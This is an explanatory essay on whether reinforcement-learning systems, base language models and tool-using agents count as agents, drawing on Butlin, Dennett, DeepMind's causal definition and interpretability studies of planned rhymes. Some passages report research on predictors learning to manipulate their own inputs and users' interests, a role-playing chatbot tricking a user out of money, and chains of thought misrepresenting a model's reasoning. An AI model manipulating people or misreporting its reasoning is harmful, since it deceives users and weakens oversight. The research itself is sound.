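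1. it responds selectively to at least some of its inputs, and does so because of a process that involves learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

Under the second condition, information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must work to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

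A system that learns and behaves instrumentally is an agent only if its learning contributes to its instrumental behaviour. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze makes each turn for the sake of later ones, but has learned nothing. If engineers mounted AlexNet on the robot to label pictures, the combination would both learn and behave instrumentally. It still would not be an agent, because the learning would have nothing to do with getting through the maze.

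### Which systems pass

DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games from pixels and the score, passes the test for agency. Q-learning credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible, so DQN learns to choose moves for what they lead to.

R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, also passes, but for a slightly different reason. It plans ahead when it chooses an action, whereas DQN passes information about later rewards back to earlier steps as it learns. As R-Max explores, it fills in one table with the state each action leads to and another with the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action in the best sequence. In the earlier two-state example, where a program could take a reward of 1 or walk on and open something worth 10, R-Max would walk on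 if it looked at least two steps ahead.

Monte Carlo control does neither, but Butlin still counts it. The program plays many complete episodes under a fixed policy and records the total reward that followed each action in each state. It then averages the totals, changes its policy to favour the actions with the highest averages, and starts again. In the two-state example, the average for walking would be higher than the average for taking. The program would never record that walking leads to state 2, but this fact would still affect the totals and therefore the policy.

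On Butlin's view, learning from reward is not enough to make a system an agent. The reward must also depend on a sequence of actions, and the learning has to take account of that. Programs that solve bandit problems generally don't qualify. They learn from reward, as DQN does, but their choices affect only the reward and not what comes next, so they have no later situation to work towards.

A route-finding program that is given a complete map as its model chooses each turn for the sake of the destination, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because it hasn't learned to do so. Butlin says that planners have little autonomy. He doesn't discuss AlphaZero, which was also given its model, the rules of the game. It should qualify, because it learned from its own games which positions were worth reaching.

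Whether a system passes Butlin's test can depend on its discount factor. With a discount factor of 0, a Q-learning program in the two-state example would give "walk" a value of 0 however large the later reward was, so it would fail. With a discount factor of 0.05, its estimate for walking would depend on the later reward, so it would presumably pass. Both programs would end up taking the reward of 1. The test can therefore separate two systems that do the same thing, because it concerns how they came to do it.

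### The frozen system and the supervised copy

Developers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. If agency were a capacity to learn, DQN would be an agent before its first game and would stop being one when its developers froze its weights. Butlin prefers to start from actions, which he defines as outputs with the right kind of cause. On this view, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after learning stops. A frozen DQN still moves the joystick left in a certain situation because moving left there led to a higher score in training.

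He considers defining actions by what happens just before them, such as a piece of reasoning, but thinks this would miss the difference between DQN and AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before producing an output.

Suppose somebody trains a second network to copy DQN by supervised learning, using only a large set of game screens, each labelled with the action DQN would choose. In the ideal case, the copy behaves exactly as DQN does. Some people conclude that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for agency, because a system trained without it can do all the same things.

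Butlin replies that the copy is not an agent. Its training compared each output with a label, so with the same labels it would have learned the same thing even if moving left led nowhere. Instrumental value shaped the labels, because DQN learned from the consequences of its moves, but it played no part in the copy's own learning. By this reasoning, a robot controller that only imitates human operators would not be an agent either, even if the operators acted purposefully.

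This verdict rests on a theory of where purposes come from. On a common view in the philosophy of biology, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping blood. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in extending this view to learning, which also preserves features because of their effects. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas overcomes everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

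Functions can belong to parts, such as hearts or individual patterns in AlexNet, but Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems. On his account, a system has a goal only if the process that shaped it used information about the later effects of its outputs to obtain more reward. He adds that this differs from a person having a goal in mind. DQN can have the goal of a high score in this sense without thinking about the score.

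### Do any of these systems act for reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that systems that use a model to search ahead are capable of something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. When R-Max chooses "walk", its tables record that walking leads to state 2 and that a reward of 10 is available there. Given the goal of obtaining reward, those facts count in favour of walking, and the program uses them to choose. DQN has only a number for each action, which indicates how good the action is but not what it leads to.

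In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that reinforcement learning systems learn to be sensitive to instrumental value, but he doesn't accept that searching ahead amounts to acting for reasons. He points out that when a person reaches for something, their brain also works out the results of possible movements, often through processes they can neither experience nor reflect on. Those calculations guide the hand, but they aren't the person's reasons, because a reason has to be a state that the system itself owns.

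Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on them as its reasons, and so endorse or revise them. On his account, beliefs must be separate enough from motives to combine with different ones, and must change in response to new evidence. A case Ludwig uses against Dretske shows why this flexibility matters, since the same belief can lead to different kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may insult you back, hit you, plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants.

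R-Max has a little of this flexibility. It keeps one table of where actions lead and another of rewards, so the same information about actions could be used for a different goal. DQN combines the two in a single estimate. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based systems could conceivably have beliefs in his sense. But R-Max does not represent the reward of 10 *as its reason* for walking, and it cannot consider whether that is a good reason.

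The disagreement depends partly on what acting for a reason requires. Dung presents belief and reflection as sufficient, and leaves open whether something less sophisticated would also be enough. If reflection were necessary, a dog that brought its lead because it wanted to go out would probably not be acting for a reason, which seems too strict. Margaryan requires self-reflexivity, which is close to Dung's standard. Someone could agree with her that current machines don't meet this requirement and still accept that DQN is a minimal agent.

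### Dennett's intentional stance

In Dennett's own theory, agency depends much less on how a system came about. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he describes predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires to attribute to it, and assuming it will do what is rational given them. Anything whose behaviour one can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

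A chess program is the usual example. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the program is trying to win and has registered the threat to its queen. Dung uses a similar test for whether a system has goals in a minimal sense, and holds that the patterns in behaviour that make such predictions work are objective. A pocket calculator fails his test because assuming that it wants to get the sum right doesn't help anyone predict what it will display.

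On this view, the supervised copy has the same goals as the original, because the same predictions work for both. Someone playing against a perfect copy of a strong chess program should expect it to defend its queen, and knowing how its developers trained it would not improve that prediction.

Dennett does think that a device's history matters to what it is for. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) imagines an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and ends up in Panama. The quarter-balboa, a Panamanian coin struck from the same stock, sets off the same mechanism. Whether the machine makes a mistake the first time it accepts one depends on how it got there, even though nothing inside it differs. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, accepting the coin is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means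 nothing, though people may soon put it to use.

Dretske could agree with all of this about a drinks machine. But he thinks there is a deeper fact about what a person's thoughts mean, regardless of which interpretation is useful. Dennett denies this and thinks the rules for interpreting the drinks machine also apply to people. He would therefore see little point in asking whether the supervised copy *really* has a goal once everyone agreed on what it would do.

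This standard may count too many things as agents, a worry that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises about a mathematical version of the intentional stance. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, so a test that looks only at what a thing actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

### The causal definition

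Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

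They show how to test for this with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

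and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The figures are reversed, and the mouse switches to the left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed where it was and the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. It would then have to set off to the left to end up on the right.

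Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's final position no longer affected whether it got cheese, changes to the ice would stop affecting its choice, because its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure of this kind correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

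Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about whether a trained system with frozen weights is an agent. On their account, a thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The resulting policy generally is not, because it stops adapting once its weights are frozen. Butlin counts the same frozen system as an agent because of how it was trained.

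A frozen DQN and its frozen supervised copy therefore have the same status under the causal definition, and in general neither is an agent. But their training responds differently to a change in the game. If the designers of an Atari game changed it so that moving left lost points, DQN's training would produce a different policy, while the copy's training would produce the same one as long as its labels stayed the same. If the copier got new labels from a retrained DQN, the copy would change too. DQN, copier and copy together would then adapt to consequences, even though no consequences were measured in the copy's own training.

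Some readers have found it odd to count a system and its creation process as one agent. One commented on the team's summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, that most people think of agents as physical objects. The same reader questioned the sharp line between a policy and a single decision, because people can change their whole policy in response to one event.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. When a company retrains a frozen system in response to the system's results, the company is part of what adapts to consequences.

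The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Using their method, Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of a simple actor-critic system. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate estimate. A coarser model of the same system has one agent, which pursues reward. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

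The definition can still reveal an influence that designers have overlooked. Some researchers proposed to stop recommendation systems from shifting people's opinions by rewarding the systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If people had reacted differently to the recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

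In a 2023 follow-up, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including some of the earlier authors, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. They list reinforcement learning policies as agents, which is easier to accept if slow adaptation through training also counts. A frozen system can sometimes adapt quickly too, if its input indicates that something has changed.

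### What history adds

Other accounts of agency are also based only on what a system is like now. Chai and Railton define an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential feature as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. R-Max has this ability, and so does a planner with a supplied model, though Butlin does not count such a planner as an agent.

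Against such accounts, Butlin can say that a system's training history determines what counts as success for it. Suppose DQN has a habit that loses it points. DQN was trained to increase its score, so the habit is a failure. The copy, which was trained to match DQN, succeeds if it reproduces the habit. Someone who looked only at the two systems' behaviour could not tell that the same move was a mistake in one and correct in the other.

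Knowing how a system learned also helps predict what it will do in new situations. Real copies are seldom perfect, since their training covers only some of the situations the original could meet. If developers resumed training both systems after a change in the game, DQN would adjust to the new consequences, while the copy would keep matching old labels. But Dennett and Kenton and colleagues can accept this and treat a system's history as *evidence* of what it will do, without making that history part of what an agent is.

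Butlin's stronger claim has strange consequences. Suppose that the copier, by chance, ended up with exactly the same weights as DQN. The two would behave identically on the same computer in every game from then on, yet only one would be an agent. Ludwig raises a similar problem for Dretske. If you learned that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what she did by her reasons. Butlin accepts the parallel consequence for his own view, that a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

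Making agency depend on how a system was trained is a serious drawback in a general theory of agency, though many philosophers accept a similar dependence on history in theories of meaning. The drawback matters more when the question is whether a system is dangerous. If a program breaks into computers, a copy trained by supervised learning would break into the same ones and do the same harm, even though it wouldn't be an agent in Butlin's sense.

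## Is a system trained only to predict an agent?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training by reward. Butlin argues that base models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 are not agents. Butlin thinks an agent must have learned to exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs. GPT-3 could not learn this in training because, as usual in prediction training, its outputs never changed what it processed next.

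Butlin thinks the way people use these models obscures this point. When a base model writes a page of text, each word becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later. But he says a system can do this only if its outputs affected its inputs in training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs, and learning to predict the next word provides neither.

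Some translation programs use a procedure called beam search, which looks more like planning. Suppose a program gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of a sentence and "A" a probability of 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search extends several likely beginnings before committing to one, so it finds the sentence that starts with "A", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

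Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the program's output is the whole sentence, which it doesn't choose for its effect on later inputs. He would say the same of a base model that learned to do a similar search internally, if the search served only to predict the next word.

He does consider prediction a crucial step on one route to agency. A model trained on human conversations might be good at predicting how a user would respond to each of several replies. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply accordingly, it would be acting for the sake of later outcomes. V-JEPA 2's robot planner is built in much the same way, with video in place of conversation.

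### The model and its characters

Butlin's verdict is about the network, but a base model can also write the words of a character who bargains, schemes or begs for his life. In September 2022, a writer known as Janus argued that the network and the character are different kinds of thing, and called the network a simulator. Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus Simulators*, explains that Janus thought language models fitted none of the hypothetical AI designs whose safety earlier theorists had debated.

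On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, which govern how people move without sharing their aims. Given a story with an ambitious villain, a base model will have the villain win or lose depending on which seems more likely in that kind of story. It can also write the hero's lines in the same scene with the same weights. The villain's goal belongs to the character and disappears when the scene ends.

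In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds make a related proposal, which is to describe a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it. If a chatbot reveals its object at the end and the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

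Dennett's intentional stance gives different results for the network and the character it writes. If a base model is writing a blackmailer's letters, a reader can predict the next one by assuming that the blackmailer wants money. That assumption wouldn't help predict the network in general, because with a different opening it would write the victim's letters. A base model could therefore have no goal beyond producing likely text, if that counts as a goal, while its character behaves as if he wants money. This describes base models' behavior but doesn't explain which computations inside the network produce the character.

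The distinction may seem unimportant once the text leads to actions, for example when somebody connects the model to an email account. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricked a user into sending real money, the user would find little consolation in learning that it was only playing a role.

The distinction between a character's goal and the network's own goal still matters for predicting and preventing harm. A character's goal depends on the text so far, so a different opening may remove it, and prediction training doesn't reward the network for restoring it. A goal the network had in all contexts would be harder to remove. However, a character can last a long time if the software keeps feeding the same story back to the network.

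### Do predictors prepare for later words?

When a language model processes a word, it can use what it computed at earlier words. Training can therefore reduce the error on the tenth word by changing what the model computes at the third, so the common claim that a language model considers only the next word is misleading.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this happens. A network might compute something useless for the present prediction because it will help with a later one, which they call pre-caching. Or the computations that help predict the next word might also happen to help with later words, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they compared ordinary networks with "myopic" ones, which were trained without letting errors at later words adjust the computations at earlier ones. Myopic training can still produce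 breadcrumbs, but it does not reward pre-caching.

The first experiment used an artificial task that was very hard without pre-caching. The network received a series of random numbers and usually had to output the current one, but sometimes it had to add up a complicated function of each of the previous ten. It was too small to calculate all ten values at once, so it did much better if it calculated each one in advance. When the sum came up 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to prepare even when the sum came up only 1 per cent of the time and about 90 per cent of the prepared values were never needed.

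Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained small networks built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The average prediction loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network that could use only the current word. So the network gained a lot from using earlier words but little from preparing for later ones. The benefit of preparing grew with model size in a set of models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

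Later studies also found that the amount of preparation varies. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2, the features that helped most with predicting future words were mainly those that were useful for the next word anyway, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small predictors had information mostly about the next few tokens when working on artificial grammars, but also about considerably later tokens when finding a path.

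### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce parts of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or rhyme.

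Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to lead up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

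The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't planned or their method had missed the plan. The model had also been trained in ways other than prediction, so the result doesn't establish that prediction alone leads to planning.

Other researchers have since looked for planning in base models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no sign of it when a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 completed the same poem, either as a base model or after further training to follow instructions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base models. They measured how a network's activity at the end of a line differed between lines that rhymed with, say, "sick" and lines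 that rhymed with "pain". Adding this difference to the network's activity at a single word made most models switch to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

The words before the rhyme often changed too. After a line ending in "brick", one model would normally have written "enduring every trick", but when steered towards the other rhyme it favoured "enduring sun and rain". Maar and colleagues also took couplets that the models had written without steering, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had made that rhyme more likely. Planning was generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning.

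Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning when Alibaba's Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. By steering the larger models, they could change the rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, and this also changed the words leading up to it. But a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words as from the changed ones, so the changes had not helped set up the rhyme. Even the model with 14 billion weights seldom planned far ahead.

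These results conflict partly because the two teams used different tests of whether the earlier words set up the rhyme. What counts as a plan also matters. The sound at the end of the first line is already in the text, so a network can carry it forward without choosing a final word. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because that word has not appeared yet. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear signs of the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest models tested from the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families.

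Planning one word ahead is easier to demonstrate. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it. When they suppressed the larger model's features for the planned word, it became less likely to write "an". Maar and colleagues could change the article in all 23 of their models.

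### Why looking ahead is not the same as influence

In training, the network anticipates "accountant" because this helps it predict "an", which a person has already written. It is never shown what would have followed "a" instead. Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan that teacher forcing (giving the network the real text at each step instead of its own predictions) may reduce the pressure to plan, since a network that wrongly favours "a" is still given "an".

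A system that learned to influence its inputs would favour text that made its later predictions easier. Suppose half the documents with a certain opening continue with a familiar nursery rhyme and the other half with random digits. The rhyme is much easier to predict, but the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the data. The network therefore learns to give each continuation a probability of one half. When people use it to write from this opening, it will start a string of random digits about half the time, even though this makes its next predictions worse.

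Planned rhymes are a problem for a simple version of Butlin's verdict. When a model writes "like a starving" to set up the rhyme "rabbit", the earlier words help produce the later one. An account based on what a system can do now, such as Chai and Railton's, could count this as a small amount of planning, but Butlin's would not if the model learned to do it only by predicting text that people had planned.

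### When a prediction changes what happens

A network's predictions sometimes change the data, although the argument about influence assumes they don't. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers retrain a model on data that its predictions have affected.

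They use a biased coin as an example, but the same mathematics can describe a share price. Suppose that a share has a 70 per cent chance of rising if the published forecast is 50 per cent. Investors follow the forecast, so every 10 points it goes above 50 add 2 points to the real chance. If a model forecasts 70 per cent, the share rises 74 per cent of the time. After retraining on these results, the model forecasts 74, which increases the real chance to 74.8. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75, where it equals the real chance.

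The model could get a better score by forecasting too high. At a forecast of 75 per cent, the average squared error is 0.1875. If the model forecast about 83 per cent, the share would rise only about 77 per cent of the time, but the average squared error would fall to 0.1833 because the outcome would be less uncertain. Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this higher forecast, because each round finds the best fit to the latest data as if a different forecast would not have changed them.

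Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down in this way if the influence is weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never settle. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that stability is possible under strong influence if part of what the model predicts, such as a product's quality, doesn't depend on the model.

Language models can also affect their successors' training data. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a particularly good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on that text, training reinforces any computation that produces the same explanation. This can happen without any reward and without either model intending it. But the new model learns from text that is fixed by the time its training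 starts, so this is closer to ordinary retraining than to a model learning that it benefits from influencing its data.

### When training rewards influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when a predictor would learn to exploit auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number is exactly zero at the next step. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to make its next prediction easier.

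Programs trained only by gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A program that happened to guess above 0.5 could have a lower error later, so the procedure was more likely to copy it. With large populations, the programs often ended up making the distorted guess, although the measure of error had not changed.

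They found a similar effect in a simulated news service that predicted which articles users would click on. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. The result shows that a different training procedure can increase a system's influence on users even if the goal is still accurate prediction. It doesn't measure how strongly real news services affect people, because the researchers built the influence into the simulation.

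A predictor that can influence its data will therefore learn to use that influence only if training or selection favours it for the easier predictions that result. Selection among competing versions can do this, particularly if there are many versions and they are replaced often.

Behaviour that brings later rewards can also arise without selection. In a separate test with rewards, one action lost half a point immediately but added a full point at the next step. A Q-learning program with a discount factor of 0 should have ignored the later gain, yet in three of five runs it chose that action 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The program usually repeated its last action, so when it took this one, it usually also received the point from having taken it the step before, and it counted that point towards the value of the current action.

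Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's influence would benefit a different program. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

A company that tries several versions of a recommender on its users and keeps the most accurate one could create the same incentive without meaning to. Butlin doesn't discuss this case, but his conditions suggest that the versions and the selection process together could qualify as an agent, even if each version was trained only to predict.

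## What changes when a predictor is trained by reward and given tools?

Few people use a base model directly, because it continues a text without reliably following instructions in it. Given an exam question, it may write four more questions instead of an answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". To make it useful, developers train it further, partly by reward, and connect it to software that carries out the commands in its outputs.

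### From base model to chatbot

The further training, called post-training, usually begins with more prediction. Developers collect examples of requests with good replies, and the network is trained to predict the replies. It learns the format of a conversation, but it is still imitating text that somebody else wrote.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give replies scores that fit these choices. A common formula is

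probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers reply A. If people prefer replies like A in 90 per cent of such comparisons, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. The language model then writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and a whole reply is an episode. Some developers replace many of the human comparisons with judgements by another language model that follows written principles.

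Comparisons measure what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of a confident wrong answer. When a result can be checked, developers can use a program to check it, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running tests on code. The most advanced models also learn in post-training to write a chain of thought before they answer, which helps with problems that take many steps. Millière and Buckner warn that the written steps can be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

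After reward training, it is misleading to say that the model only predicts the next word. The network still outputs a probability for every token, but these probabilities are now a policy that training has adjusted to earn reward, and they no longer estimate how often people would write each token. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", which is inferring that a model can do nothing more sophisticated than predict tokens because developers first trained it to predict them. This inference leaves out the later training and wrongly assumes that the network learned to do only what training measured.

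### Rewards for whole tasks

In agentic reinforcement learning, an episode is a whole task, whereas a chatbot's episode typically ends with its reply. The model outputs requests to read files, search for information or run programs, and each result becomes part of its next input. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, lists research that applies such training to operating phones, browsing the web, using tools and writing software.

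Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming, search and more than 150 types of simulated software service, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). On the simulated services, the reward depended partly on whether the model's requests were valid and whether the database ended up in the right state. A model that reported cancelling a hotel booking would lose reward if the booking was still there. A judge also assessed whether the result was what the user wanted. The developers randomised the tools' names so that the model could not rely on memorised ones.

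Xiaomi trained its model to write and repair code in about 120,000 environments. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says this also improved the model's results in mathematics, general reasoning and other tasks that involve tools. By 2026 developers were clearly using multi-step reward training on a large scale, though the number of environments doesn't show what share of all training this was.

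### A coding task, call by call

Even after this training, the model only turns text into more text. A separate program, called the harness, acts on that text. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a loop in which the harness prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, and puts the result in a new prompt. The model has no memory between calls, so every prompt has to include the relevant history.

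Suppose a user reports that the invoices page leaves out the last day of each month, and asks for a fix. The harness builds the first prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools (for searching, reading, editing and running commands) and the user's request. The model outputs a request to search the project for the invoice filter. The harness recognises the request by its format, runs the search and adds the result to the record. It then calls the model again with the whole record, and the model outputs a request to read one of the files.

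The file shows that the filter keeps invoices dated *before* the end date, and that the page uses 31 March as the end date for March. On the third call, the model writes a test that checks whether an invoice from 31 March appears in the March list, and has the harness run it. The test fails, which confirms the fault. On the fourth call, the model changes "before" to "on or before" and runs all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails because a quarterly report uses the same filter with 1 April as its end date and now includes an invoice from April.

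On the fifth call, the model undoes its change and edits the invoices page instead, so that the page also gives the first day of the next month. All the tests pass. On the sixth call, the model outputs a command to open a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers accept the change. This harness requires the user's permission before anything leaves their computer, so it waits until the user agrees. On the seventh call, the model writes a summary with no further commands, and the harness ends the loop.

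These steps are typical of such work, as the survey *AI Agentic Programming* (2025) describes it. The user supplied the goal, and the model chose where to look, what to test and what to do when its first repair broke something else. The harness contained no information about invoices, but its programmers had decided which tools were available, which actions needed permission and when the loop would end.

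In a longer task, the record would outgrow what the model can process at once, so the harness would have to summarise it. The harness could also start a second loop with a fresh prompt to handle a single step, and that loop could start others. Companies call the result a swarm of agents. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better name.

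### Do these systems meet Butlin's conditions?

Butlin argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not an agent because its training gave it no way to learn that an output could be valuable because of its consequences. Rewarding a model for whole tasks gives it a way to learn this.

Suppose the training program has the model attempt the same repair eight times, with a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. In four attempts the model writes a new test first, and three of these succeed. In the other four it starts editing straight away, and one succeeds. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives each success +0.5 and each failure −0.5. Writing a test first therefore totals 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, while editing straight away totals −1. Training makes the model more likely to write a test first, although there is no reward for writing one.

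Butlin returned to the subject in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025). According to slides for a course at Sorbonne University, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his test is still sensitivity to instrumental value. That sensitivity has to come from a systematic capacity to learn, so one lucky change is not enough, and neither is behaviour that depends wholly on what the designer knew.

He applies this to four kinds of system. A chatbot without reward training is a borderline case, depending on how systematically it can learn from the text in its prompt. A chatbot like ChatGPT qualifies because its reward covers a whole reply, so training can reinforce early words for what they make possible later. His reservation is that the training treats each prompt separately, not the conversation as a whole.

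Butlin also counts the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. The software stores each character's observations, periodically has the language model draw general conclusions from them, and includes the character's goals and relevant memories in each prompt. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. The clearest case is Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses what it finds in later ones. Both systems can learn through changes to their stored text while the model's weights stay fixed.

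A 2026 coding agent has a stronger claim to agency than ChatGPT had, because its reward covers the whole task. It may also learn through stored notes. But Butlin distinguishes having goals from having desires. He thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and the system must have acquired it through a process that tends to make its desires fit together. The characters in Smallville could reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which the designers had fixed. They were agents on his account, but they had no autonomy over their goals.

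### Dung's five dimensions

Butlin's test gives a yes or a no, with some borderline cases. Dung instead describes an agent by its position on five dimensions and doesn't assume that we can always say which of two systems is more of an agent.

Minimal *goal-directedness* means seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations, as bacteria do when they avoid harmful substances. In the higher form, a system evaluates an action by combining separate information about its outcome and how valuable that outcome is. Minimal *autonomy* is the ability to start activity without someone intervening. At the high end, a system relies mostly on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer did not give it. Dung's "autonomy" therefore covers part of operational autonomy, and includes autonomy of goals only at the high end.

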